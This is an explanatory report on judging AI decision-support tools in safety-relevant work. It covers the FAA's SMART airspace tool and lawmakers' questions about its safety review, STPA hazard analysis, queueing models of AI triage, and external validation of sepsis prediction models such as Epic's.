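Unlike a chat tool, the FAA's SMART was always meant for the operation where people use it. The dispute is over whether its advice on routes and schedules affects safety.

The FAA began limited use of the tool on 21 September 2026 at the three main airports around Washington, with a planned 90-day evaluation. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) reports that Duffy, the transportation secretary, had said in August that the staged rollout would finish in spring 2027. In October the FAA added the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions. On 10 November, day 50 of the planned 90, it extended the tool to all 22 of its air route traffic control centres, as AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports.

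On 9 October, lawmakers had asked for a pause. In their letter, which the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, they asked whether the FAA had completed and signed a safety risk management document, whether it had shortened any review to meet the launch date, and what results would make the 90-day evaluation a success. They also asked how the FAA records refusals of the tool's suggestions, and cited research on automation bias among overworked staff. Later that month, most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

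A second letter, from two dozen House Democrats, followed on 24 November. CNA reports that they asked to see the data the FAA had used to validate SMART and asked what would keep air traffic control reliable if the tool failed. They also cited reports that the FAA might have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The agency declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers.

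### The FAA's case

The FAA's main argument is that SMART runs separately from the systems that control towers and en route centres use to keep aircraft apart. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, made this argument to a House subcommittee on 1 December and also mentioned a safety officer embedded in the project, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. Duffy has called the tool essentially "dumb AI".

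People also review every suggestion before it affects a flight, and an airline can decline a new route even after local managers have accepted it. There is some evidence that reviewers do refuse suggestions. Delta Air Lines told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations on 4 November (*Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026).

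Bedford also explained the early expansion, saying that airlines and others in the industry had asked to try SMART on routes outside the capital region and that the FAA was still validating it with them. He also argued that doing without the tool has drawbacks. A storm had recently moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport had to divert. SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it.

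The lawmakers' second letter mentions the nationwide halt to flights on 13 November, three days after the expansion. Bedford's account of the halt does not involve SMART. A contractor's technician was installing a router on a fibre-optic line in Arkansas when the network became unstable and flooded older copper lines with messages, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026).

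These points make a good case that SMART is unlikely to cause a collision directly, but they are a much weaker account of how the FAA tested the tool. At the hearing, Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford cited the safety officer and the tool's separation from controllers' systems but named no benchmark, MeriTalk reports.

Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the full committee, argued that if SMART left controllers' work unchanged, the aviation unions would be confirming it, and that he was hearing the opposite. The controllers' union, which had no part in the project, has been more guarded in public and says it "cannot speak to its effect" on its members. A representative of the airline dispatchers, who would handle the suggested route changes, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that they did not yet know the tool's effect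 either. Two groups with close knowledge of the work have therefore not vouched for the tool, though none of these statements is evidence of danger.

The FAA reports that 180 flights rerouted over seven weeks saved an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each, or about 30 hours of flying time in total. Infobae notes that the FAA has not explained how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with. These figures measure efficiency, and even if accurate, they would not show how often a suggestion was unsafe or what the reviewers did about it.

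Atlanta's acceptance rate of 86% is ambiguous for a similar reason. Managers may have accepted 50 suggestions because all 50 were good, or because they had no time to look closely. Investigators could learn more from the eight refusals, if somebody wrote down the reasons.

News since the hearing has mostly been about funding. On 2 December Duffy defended a request to Congress for another $50.1 billion, including $600 million for strategic traffic flow tools, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Prioritizes Network, Cloud, and Automation in $50.1B FAA Request*.

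### When a planning tool becomes safety-relevant

In their October letter, the lawmakers ask whether the Department of Transportation has classed SMART as high-impact, and point out that M-25-21 lists traffic control systems among the categories presumed to be high-impact. On the most natural reading, though, it lists only the "safety-critical functions" of such systems, and only where AI is a principal basis for the decision. The FAA could argue that scheduling is not such a function and that its managers make the decisions. It could also have treated the Washington launch as a pilot, although a tool in all 22 centres is hard to describe as limited in scale. The FAA's public statements do not make clear which view it took.

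The agency's descriptions of the tool differ on whether it is meant to help with safety. At the launch, FedScoop reported that SMART was meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the tool a "planning layer" beside existing systems. It says that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart and that "SMART helps them do that." If so, bad plans could presumably make that job harder.

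A sensible test is whether a wrong plan could leave the people who carry it out with a situation they cannot reliably handle. A tool can fail this test even if it is not connected to any control system. Suppose the company that runs the control room buys software to schedule its repair crews, and the software receives no fault reports. One night it sends both gas crews to the far end of the district to save forty minutes of driving, and a leak near the depot waits two hours for a crew.

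For SMART, weather is the clearest example. The FAA's technology chief, Rebecca Guy, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that better weather information now allows flights that the older system would often have ruled out. If the information is better, those flights are no less safe and passengers arrive sooner. If a forecast is wrong, aircraft may head towards a storm that the older system would have kept them away from. Pilots and controllers could still turn them, but they would have to do so later, and perhaps for several aircraft at once.

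Reroutes could also cause crowding. A local manager might approve five reasonable reroutes one at a time and send them all through airspace where a controller is already busy. SMART takes controller staffing into account, which may prevent this, but the public evidence does not show how well it does so.

Even if the software stayed the same, a judgment that SMART was outside safety review might have been reasonable in September but wrong by the following summer, because its use could grow. At 180 flights in seven weeks, or three to four a day, losing SMART for an afternoon would hardly matter. If planners came to depend on it for most of the country's traffic, an outage during a storm could be serious.

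### What inspections can establish

Inspectors can find that nobody thought a tool needed testing, a failure that no test of the tool would reveal. Inspections can also be quick. VA's inspectors published their first warning three months after they started, and the department began to change its arrangements before they published the full review.

Inspectors who work from documents and interviews learn which checks people recorded but little about how much harm occurred. The VA Office of Inspector General, for example, did not compare a sample of AI-written notes with what patients had said. Its review describes a risk to patients but identifies no patient who was harmed, and there may have been none.

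Paperwork can mislead, whether it is present or missing. VA's 90 inventory entries show that somebody filled in the fields, but not whether the tests were careful. Missing paperwork does not prove that nobody did the work. The FAA may have a signed safety assessment of SMART that it has not released. Most of the people publicly asking for it are the administration's political opponents, and an agency may answer them slowly for reasons unrelated to safety. An investigation by the Government Accountability Office would be more informative because its auditors could ask for the file itself.

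An inspector in the control room could discover within a day that the night shift was using an unassessed AI office assistant to rank fault reports. Finding out whether its rankings had ever delayed the response to a gas leak would take much longer. Someone would have to recover the old conversations and compare each ranking with what engineers later found at the machine, and engineers may not have checked every fault.

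## Hazard analysis and models of the work queue

Engineers can analyse hazards and model the work queue while the fault-report tool is still a proposal, whereas an inspection can only examine what an organisation has already done. The hazard analysis works out how the control room might reach a dangerous state, and the queue model calculates how long reports would wait.

The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) sets out a standing procedure of this kind for changes to air traffic control. Staff describe the system, identify its hazards, and then analyse, assess and treat the risk. The agency concedes in the manual that operations complying with its rules have occasionally introduced risk. This procedure would produce the safety risk management document that lawmakers asked about for SMART.

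### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Traditional hazard analysis looks for parts that fail. In a fault tree, for example, engineers start from an accident such as an explosion, trace the combinations of failures that could cause it, and combine the probabilities of those failures. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that this approach suits electromechanical equipment but not software or people, because their errors do not follow a known probability distribution.

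It can also overlook accidents in which every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas describe how car ferries in Washington State came to a standstill one day because rental cars could not be driven off. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as parked cars do on a ferry.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such interactions. Analysts treat safety as a problem of control. They examine who or what acts on the operation, what those controllers know about it, and how their actions could lead to harm. The same reasoning applies to machine learning. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard.

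### The fault-report tool under STPA

The analysis begins with losses, the outcomes that the organisation wants to prevent. For the control room, these could be death or injury and major damage to the plant. Analysts then name the hazards that could lead to them:

- An urgent fault goes without a response for longer than is safe.
- Operators act on equipment that is not in the state they believe it is in.
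- No repair crew is free when an urgent fault needs one.

They also draw a boundary around what the organisation can change. Here, this boundary includes the operators, the repair crews and the supervisor who sets the threshold, but not the weather.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The tool controls the order of the queue, operators control the plant by switching equipment and sending crews, and the supervisor controls staffing and the threshold. Arrows in the other direction show feedback, such as what a crew found at the machine. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also counts training, human oversight and government regulation as controllers. The diagram alone can expose a problem, such as the one in this room, where crews tell the operators what they found but nobody tells the tool's developers.

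The analysts then ask how each action could be unsafe. Thomas (2020) gives four ways, which form the columns of the table.

| Action | Not given | Wrongly given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool flags a report | A gas leak stays unflagged while the crew reads only flagged reports | Eight false alarms go ahead of a leak | The tool flags a leak only after the third report of it | The tool drops the flag when a gas reading dips for a minute |
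| The tool suggests what to do | A new operator gets no advice on an unfamiliar fault | The tool suggests a standby pump that a crew has taken apart | The tool suggests restarting a pump before closing a valve | The tool stops advising ventilation while gas remains |
| An operator sends a crew | Nobody goes to the leak | The only crew goes to a false alarm | The crew sets out forty minutes late | The operator recalls the crew before it finds the leak |
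| The supervisor has someone read the unflagged reports | Nobody reads them on a short-staffed night | The reading takes the only operator away from a flagged leak | Someone reads them the next morning | The supervisor ends the practice after a quiet month |

Each entry in the hazard analysis needs a context, such as whether the crew also reads the reports that the classifier doesn't flag. In a test of the classifier alone, a missed leak would count as the same error whether or not the crew reads those reports.

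### From causes to requirements

The last step is to find out why each unsafe action might happen. The tool could fail to flag a leak because night crews mislabelled its training data, or because other software cut off the end of the report. As causes of unsafe actions by people, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists missing, late or unclear feedback, a wrong mental model of the system, and errors in procedures or instructions. An operator has a wrong mental model if they believe that an empty urgent list means the plant has no problems.

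Some causes involve no fault in the software. Suppose the tool flags a gas leak and puts it at the top of the list. One operator opens the report, and the software removes it from the other operator's screen so that two people do not work on it. The first operator then answers a phone call about another site, as the procedure requires, while the second sees an empty list. Nobody is responding to the leak, although the classification was right, the software met its specification and both operators followed the rules.

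Analysts turn such scenarios into safety requirements, worded so that someone can test them. Three for this room might be:

- If nobody records an action within five minutes of opening an urgent report, the report returns to the top of every operator's list.
- The tool suggests a pump only if the maintenance register shows that it is in service.
- A person reads every unflagged report within an hour.

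A safeguard can create new hazards, so the analysts add each new safeguard to the diagram and repeat the process. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. In the control room, a report that returns to every screen might lead two operators to each send a crew to the same leak, leaving no crew for the next one.

### How good is the method?

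Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios that those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They report that in some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only those using STPA found the cause. However, Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and the comparisons they cite are not specific to AI.

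There is less evidence on AI systems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a tool that monitors drug prescriptions and to a face recognition system used in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. This is encouraging, though a careful team using another method might have found the same hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby still want new hazard-analysis methods suited to AI.

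*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems. One was a Dutch tool, still in development, to warn clinicians that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The paper concluded that STPA's steps carry over to AI but need adapting, for instance because some models are opaque. It did not compare STPA with another method on the same systems, so it shows that STPA can be used on such systems but not whether it is the best choice.

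Their preparation also shows how much an analysis depends on who takes part. For the sepsis tool, the lead author met the machine-learning developer and a data scientist and relied mainly on a published paper. For an insulin-dosing system, she met two researchers monthly for eight months. Developers know how a model works, but they may not know that nurses silence an alarm during feeding. In the control room, a team without a night-shift operator could easily miss the phone call at 02:10. The table of unsafe actions prompts participants to consider each possibility, but they still need to know how the work is done.

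STPA also doesn't estimate how often a scenario will occur. Its description of the lost leak would be the same whether the leak was lost weekly or once in thirty years. The FAA's procedure then rates the risk of each hazard, which requires an estimate of likelihood. For most entries in the table, that estimate has to come from tests, experiments or experience, but engineers can calculate a first estimate for waiting times.

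### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose reports arrive at random, at an average rate of λ = 10 an hour. The operators work as one team on one report at a time and can handle an average of μ = 12 an hour, or one every five minutes. Their handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. The load ρ, the share of time the team is busy, is λ/μ = 10/12, or 83%.

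If the team takes reports in order of arrival, the mean wait before it opens one is

W = ρ / (μ − λ) = 0.833 / 2 = 0.417 hours, or 25 minutes.

This wait is long even though the team has spare capacity, because random arrivals bunch together and the team cannot use idle time from quiet periods to handle work that arrives later.

Suppose the tool now sends flagged reports to the front of the queue, and the team finishes its current report before taking the next. Cobham calculated the waiting times in such queues in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954), using urgent messages on a crowded communication channel as an example. Odoni's *Queueing Systems* (2006) derives them step by step.

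A flagged report waits for the rest of the report in hand and for any flagged reports ahead of it. The first part, R, averages 4.17 minutes. The team is busy 83% of the time, and with exponential handling times a report in progress has five more minutes to run on average, however long it has already taken. For the second part, let ρ<sub>f</sub> be the load from flagged reports alone. At the middle threshold in the earlier example, the tool flags 5.85% of reports, so ρ<sub>f</sub> = 0.0585 × 0.833 = 0.049. The number of flagged reports already waiting is, on average, their arrival rate times their mean wait, so clearing them takes ρ<sub>f</sub> × W<sub>f</sub>. This gives W<sub>f</sub> = R + ρ<sub>f</sub>W<sub>f</sub>, or

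W<sub>f</sub> = R / (1 − ρ<sub>f</sub>) = 4.17 / 0.951 = 4.4 minutes.

An unflagged report waits for all the work already in the room, which takes 25 minutes on average, and also for flagged reports that arrive later and go ahead of it. So W<sub>u</sub> = W + ρ<sub>f</sub>W<sub>u</sub>, or

W<sub>u</sub> = W / (1 − ρ<sub>f</sub>) = 25 / 0.951 = 26.3 minutes.

The tool catches 90 of every 100 urgent reports, so the mean wait for urgent reports is 0.90 × 4.4 + 0.10 × 26.3 = 6.6 minutes, compared with 25 minutes without the tool. The ten missed reports wait only about a minute longer than they would without it.

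The mean wait across all reports is still 25 minutes. Virtamo explains this in *Priority queues* using Kleinrock's conservation law. When all classes take equally long to handle, changing the order cannot change the average number of reports waiting, so sorting shortens the wait for some reports only by lengthening it for others.

### Choosing the threshold again

The same formulas apply to the other thresholds from the earlier example. The last row adds a poorer model, which has to flag 40% of all reports to catch 97 of 100 urgent ones.

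| Setting | Urgent reports caught, of 100 | Share of all reports flagged | Wait if flagged (min) | Wait if unflagged (min) | Mean wait of urgent reports (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | – | – | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| High threshold | 70 | 1.7% | 4.2 | 25.4 | 10.6 |
| Middle threshold | 90 | 5.85% | 4.4 | 26.3 | 6.6 |
| Low threshold | 97 | 15.8% | 4.8 | 28.8 | 5.5 |
| Low threshold, poorer model | 97 | 40% | 6.3 | 37.5 | 7.2 |

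With the original model, each reduction in the threshold shortens the mean wait for urgent reports. With the poorer model, going from the middle threshold to the lowest catches seven more urgent reports but raises the mean wait for urgent reports from 6.6 to 7.2 minutes. The 97 urgent reports caught at the lowest threshold queue behind many false alarms, and the three missed wait 37.5 minutes. If the tool flagged everything, every report would wait 25 minutes again.

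The mean wait can hide long delays that matter. Without the tool, the share of reports that wait longer than t hours is ρe<sup>−(μ−λ)t</sup>, so half of all reports wait more than fifteen minutes. At the middle threshold, only about 5% of flagged reports wait that long, by the same formula with their arrival rate in place of λ. More than half of the urgent reports that the tool misses still wait more than fifteen minutes.

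The formula also shows whether this crew could meet a requirement that a person read every unflagged report within an hour. It could not, because at least 11% of unflagged reports, or about one every hour, would wait longer. If extra staff raised capacity from 12 reports an hour to 15, fewer than 1% would wait that long. The extra staff would also cut the mean wait for all reports from 25 minutes to 8 without any AI, so managers should compare adding staff with using a tool before they buy one.

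Operators can improve on a fixed order because they often recognise a false alarm before they finish handling it. In *Scheduling with Predictions*, Cho, Henderson and Shmoys (2022) model a radiologist who learns partway through a case whether it is truly urgent and may set it aside if it is not. They prove that a simple threshold rule for this choice is optimal in a simplified setting where all cases are present at the start and take equally long. They also cite earlier models of queues and ambulance dispatch that allow for errors in judging urgency.

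### When the room gets busier

Waits grow very quickly as the load approaches capacity. Odoni gives the example of a runway that can handle 48 aircraft an hour. A 1% increase in traffic lengthens the average wait by about 3% when the load is 30 aircraft an hour, but by 19%, from 625 seconds to 743, when it is 45.

In a queue with fixed priorities, nearly all of this growth falls on the lowest class. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (2020) shows that as the load nears capacity, the expected wait of the lowest class grows without limit while the waits of the higher classes stay bounded. If the control room receives 11.5 reports an hour instead of 10, with the threshold in the middle, flagged reports wait 5.1 minutes, hardly more than before, but unflagged ones wait about two hours. A supervisor who watched only the flagged reports would barely notice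 the change, even though one urgent report in ten would be among the unflagged ones.

A real storm would probably be worse than the formulas predict, because they assume that faults occur independently, whereas a storm causes many at once. They also assume that operators work just as fast and trust each flag just as much after a night of false alarms, which can only be tested in experiments with operators.

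### Reports that nobody opens

So far, the team has eventually read every report. Suppose instead that the company lets the software close reports it classifies as routine, without anyone reading them. The team would then never read the 88 or so urgent reports that the tool misses each year, and the mean wait for urgent reports would be infinite, however quickly the team dealt with the rest.

The room's statistics would look excellent. The team would receive only about 14 reports a day, and the mean wait before it opened one would fall from 25 minutes to about 15 seconds. That average would exclude unread reports, because they have no opening time. Managers might reasonably conclude that the room had too many staff and cut jobs, which would leave nobody to read the routine reports if the company later decided that they should be read.

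As a compromise, the crew could skim the unflagged reports at the end of each eight-hour shift. A missed report would then wait about four hours on average. Even if skimming took no time, the average wait for all urgent reports would be about 24 minutes, almost the same as with no tool. But 90 of every 100 would wait seconds and the other ten would wait hours, and whether that is an improvement depends on how fast a typical fault gets worse.

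### Queue models of AI in radiology

The most developed published models of this kind come from scientists at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They study triage software, which flags scans that may show an emergency so that a radiologist reads them sooner. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) calculate the mean wait of patients with the disease as in the control-room example, by weighting the flagged and unflagged waits by sensitivity. But they assume that a radiologist stops reading the current scan whenever a flagged one arrives. Under that rule, flagged reports in the control room would wait about 15 seconds instead of 4.4 minutes, but there would be up to 14 interruptions a day, 12 of them for false alarms.

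The paper found that triage software helps most in a busy clinic with few staff. For a single radiologist who is busy 80% of the time and takes ten minutes per scan, software with 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity saved patients with the disease roughly 36 minutes. In a quiet clinic it saved them only a few minutes. The paper also mentions a saving of about an hour for almost the same busy clinic, which cannot be right because the whole wait without the software is 40 minutes by the standard formula. To convert time saved into reduced disability, the paper uses a published estimate that 3.9% of stroke patients have less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment starts. This conversion holds only if reading a scan earlier leads to earlier treatment, which it won't if the operating theatre is occupied.

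The FDA team and radiologists at the University of Chicago then compared the model with real waits. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,252 chest scans of patients with a suspected blood clot in the lungs, from before and after one hospital introduced triage software. The team measured the time from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report for patients who did have a clot.

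| Period | Before the software (min) | After (min) | Observed saving (min, 95% interval) | Predicted saving (min, 95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 (23.2 to 38.1) |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 (1.8 to 2.6) |

The model correctly predicted a large time saving during working hours, when a new scan arrived every 2.2 minutes, and almost none at other times, when one arrived every 3.2 minutes. This could help explain why earlier studies disagreed. One found that triage software saved a statistically significant 12 minutes for such patients, while another found a saving of 7 minutes, which could easily have been due to chance.

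The match is limited evidence for the model because the observed intervals are wide enough to fit many predictions. The prediction for working hours also assumes three radiologists. The hospital's timestamps could not show how many were available, and its radiologists said three or four. With four, the model predicts a saving close to zero. The researchers discarded 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because staff had typed in completion times later than the finished reports. The before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the software's effect from those of other changes at the hospital between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes the start of the pandemic. Trials in live operations can separate these effects better.

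The Chicago comparison also covers only the patients the software was meant to help. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, model how long other patients wait. In one simulation, a single radiologist reads brain scans for three emergencies: a blocked artery, bleeding under the brain's outer lining and bleeding around the brain's surface. Two software tools flag the first two conditions but not the third. Patients with the first two wait less, but patients with the third wait significantly longer than they would without AI, even though both tools work as intended. The only patients with the third condition who benefit are those whose scans a tool flags by mistake.

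Mastrianni and colleagues checked the simulation against queueing formulas, but they had no clinical data to confirm it, because few hospitals could identify every condition in a reading list and record when someone opened each scan. A control room could collect such data more easily, since its software can log when an operator opens each report and crews can record what the fault turned out to be. For a tool trained on leaks and overheating bearings, the log would show whether reports of other problems, such as a cut perimeter fence, wait longer than they did before the tool was introduced.

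## Tests on recorded cases

Before using the tool for live work, the control room can run it on old reports with known outcomes. This tests the assumption in the queue calculations that the tool catches 90 of every 100 urgent reports.

### Scoring a tool on the past

Testers might start with last year's reports and give each one a reference label, urgent or routine, according to what the crew found at the machine. They set the threshold, then give the tool each report as it stood on arrival, without the repair notes added later. They compare the tool's flags with the labels to count catches, misses and false alarms.

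The test means little if the model learned from the same reports, because it may have memorised them. Developers therefore hold back some of their cases for an internal validation. Those cases still come from the developers' own site and reflect its machines, labelling habits and wording. In an external validation, testers run the finished model on cases from a site that was not involved in its development. If crews at the developers' plant write that a pump "tripped" and crews in the control room write that it "dropped out", only the external test can show whether the model misreads the unfamiliar phrase.

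Models usually score lower when tested on data from a source not used in training. A sepsis model trained on American intensive care records reached an AUROC of 0.84 on held-back American patients but only 0.67 on patients in Berlin, according to *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026). Part of that drop may come from the labels, because the Berlin records had no laboratory cultures and the researchers had to infer infection from courses of antibiotics. For models that predict kidney injury, the review *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* found that the AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on outside data. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, found that only 27 included external validation, which tests a model on outside data.

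### The Epic sepsis model in Michigan

Epic Systems sells health-record software to a large share of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Malcom notes in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that about one in three patients who die in hospital have sepsis. Each hospital chooses the threshold for an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, for which Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

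Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on records from their own hospital at the University of Michigan. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts on 18% of all stays. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

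Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital does before using the model. It also said they had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ordinary ward staff would need a higher one.

The choice of threshold does not explain the model's poor performance. The threshold of 6 was within the range that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

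A better argument for Epic is that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, and might have helped them. There was one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert, and a hospital could reasonably decide that one chance of earlier treatment is worth 38 checks.

Sepsis may also have been harder to predict in Michigan's patients than in most others. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that when researchers later tested the model at nine hospitals, it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other conditions in very sick patients.

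### What the model had learned to predict

Epic and the Michigan team had labelled sepsis cases differently. According to Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, Epic counted a hospital stay as a sepsis case if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill in different ways, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

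Such a label is a proxy, an easily recorded substitute for what people want to know. Epic wanted to predict sepsis but trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise it. The model's inputs made this worse. They included medication orders, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, so the model could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment.

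Suppose the control room's developers made the same mistake. They labelled a report urgent if an operator sent a crew, and they let the model read the dispatch log. The model would learn to classify a report as urgent when the log showed that a crew had been sent. It would do very well on past cases, but in use it would alert operators to leaks they had already sent crews to.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the Epic model's performance came from this kind of leakage. They scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, each time discarding more of its later predictions. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

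| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so they could have learned little from most of the model's correct alerts.

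Leakage does not explain the whole fall. A model has less data early in a stay, and a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders also dropped, from 0.60 to 0.51. The scoring method may have contributed too. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis often had days of scores, while those with sepsis typically had hours. A longer series of scores tends to have a higher maximum by chance alone. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded that other organisations had studied the model in clinical use and reported benefits to patients, a claim best tested by trials in live operations.

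Even the criteria that Michigan used are a compromise. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which most researchers use. A model that predicted Sepsis-3 two hours ahead would therefore be about five hours late by these clinicians' judgment.

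### A better model and new ways to score it

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems that had retrained it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The second version performed better at every site and threshold.

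To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. With a threshold of 37, the first site would have caught fewer than 60%. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. The researchers excluded them because the model is unreliable in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as misses would lower the model's sensitivity there to about 42%. These patients are already ill when they arrive, so staff may well recognise many of them without help.

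Another weakness is that the Sepsis-3 label counts a patient only if someone orders both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom everyone overlooked would not count as a miss. An alert can also help create its own label if it prompts a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests that this effect was small.

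The choice of sepsis definition can change the result as much as a new model would. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals around Boston without showing clinicians its scores, then applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits. One definition gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94, another gave 3,881 and 0.85, and the third, Sepsis-3, gave 5,832 and 0.89.

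Easy cases also raised the score. In two thirds of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among admitted patients, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all visits. Similarly, a fault-report tool could score higher if its test included many requests for light bulbs, but operators need to know whether it can tell a dangerous pump fault from other pump faults.

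When a model scores the same patient every 15 minutes, testers must also decide which score counts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tried two methods on the same 31,951 hospital stays. They first compared the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis with the highest score of each patient who never developed it. The AUROC was 0.86. Because clinicians do not know in advance which eight hours matter, they then went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed a given score within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

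Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute using a model without local training, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later alerts that would have been correct. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 with local training when they scored individual predictions over an eight-hour horizon, so the poor result in Tuttle's study is not inevitable.

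Reviews of many studies support the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined 22 outside tests of several Epic tools. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range that Epic had reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. An Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies concerned first-generation models, and pointed to the four-site test of the new one. That reply is fair for the new version, but by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025, compared with 95 using its replacement.

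Sepsis models other than Epic's show the same pattern. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 studies of models that predict sepsis in real time in *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance*. The median AUROC was 0.886 for predictions six hours before onset and fell to 0.783 in external tests that covered the patient's whole stay. The median utility score fell much further, from 0.381 in internal tests to −0.164 in external ones.

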